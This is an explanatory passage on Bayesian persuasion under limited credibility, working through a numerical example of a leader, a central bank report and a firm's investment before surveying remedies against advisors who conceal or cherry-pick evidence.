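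In one example, a head of state wants a firm to invest in her country, whose economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm can make a large investment of 2, a small one of 1, or none. The large investment is best for the firm if it puts the chance of a good economy at 75 per cent or more, none is best below 25 per cent, and the small one is best otherwise. The leader commissions a report from the central bank and announces how the bank will prepare it. With probability χ the bank follows the announced method. Otherwise the leader secretly decides the report's contents. The firm knows χ but cannot tell whether the leader has tampered with the report.

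If tampering is impossible, the leader commissions a report that is right three times out of four. A good report raises the firm's belief to 75 per cent. A bad one lowers it to 25 per cent, which is just high enough for the firm to make the small investment. The firm invests 1.5 on average.

If χ is two thirds, a good report of that quality would no longer bring about a large investment, because the leader would also issue one whenever she tampered. She has to commission a better report to make up for this, one that always reveals the truth if nobody interferes. The firm then sees a good report in every good economy and in a third of the bad ones, so its belief after a good report is

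(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 · 1/3) = 0.75,

again just enough. If χ falls to 0.66, the same calculation gives 0.746. No report, however accurate, can now persuade the firm to make the large investment, and the leader does best to tell it nothing.

| Chance that nobody tampers | Average investment | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 66.7% | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 66% | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The firm's belief that the report is honest barely changes between the last two rows, yet its reliance on good reports collapses. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that whenever commitment is of any value to the advisor, such a collapse occurs for some initial belief and some level of credibility. It rarely happens as soon as credibility falls below 100 per cent. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) confirms that an advisor's influence typically survives a slight loss of full credibility, even if she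 cannot count on her preferred equilibrium. The collapse usually comes at some lower level, which an institution under growing political pressure may cross without much warning.

Strengthening the institution therefore protects the advisor's influence, but it does not always benefit the decision maker. The firm earns most when χ is two thirds, because a leader who is not fully trusted has to commission a more informative report. If χ rose to one, the firm's profit would fall to 0.25, the same as it would earn with no report.

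Hu and Lei (2023), in *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets*, reach a similar conclusion about experts who also sell the remedy, such as doctors and car mechanics. In their model, monitoring forces the expert to report a test result truthfully with some probability. Once that probability is high enough, the expert runs a fully revealing test and captures the whole benefit through prices, so the client gets better information but is no better off. Even if someone else sets the prices, more monitoring does not raise the client's highest possible payoff.

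### Choosing a remedy

A decision maker who suspects that an advisor is concealing evidence needs to find out whether she has any to conceal. He can learn this from a rival who has seen the same file or from a log kept by an outsider. Questioning the advisor can also help, if her own side can reply. If he makes disclosure compulsory without any of these checks, she can still claim that she has nothing to disclose.

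When an advisor selects which trials to show, the decision maker already knows she has more evidence than she is showing, and a rival who may also show only one trial adds little. He should limit the choice of evidence, either by naming a few trials before the results come in or by reserving a space for each study. If he can verify one fact himself, he can let her choose the evidence and hold it to a higher standard.

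Checking a vague claim is of little use, because a broad enough claim will pass any check. The judge could catch the lawyer only because the lawyer first had to say exactly what each witness had told the police. A decision maker should therefore require precise claims before checking them, as long as the advisor knows the exact answer. A rival advisor helps less when the two sides dispute what the evidence means, because both can offer explanations that fit it.

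Unknown motives are the hardest of the four to address directly. Disclosing the advisor's fee has worked best where she can refuse the fee and the decision maker holds it against her if she accepts. Where she cannot refuse, he may do better with a remedy that works whatever her motives are. For example, he can name the trial he wants to see before anyone knows its result, so that her fee cannot influence which one he sees.
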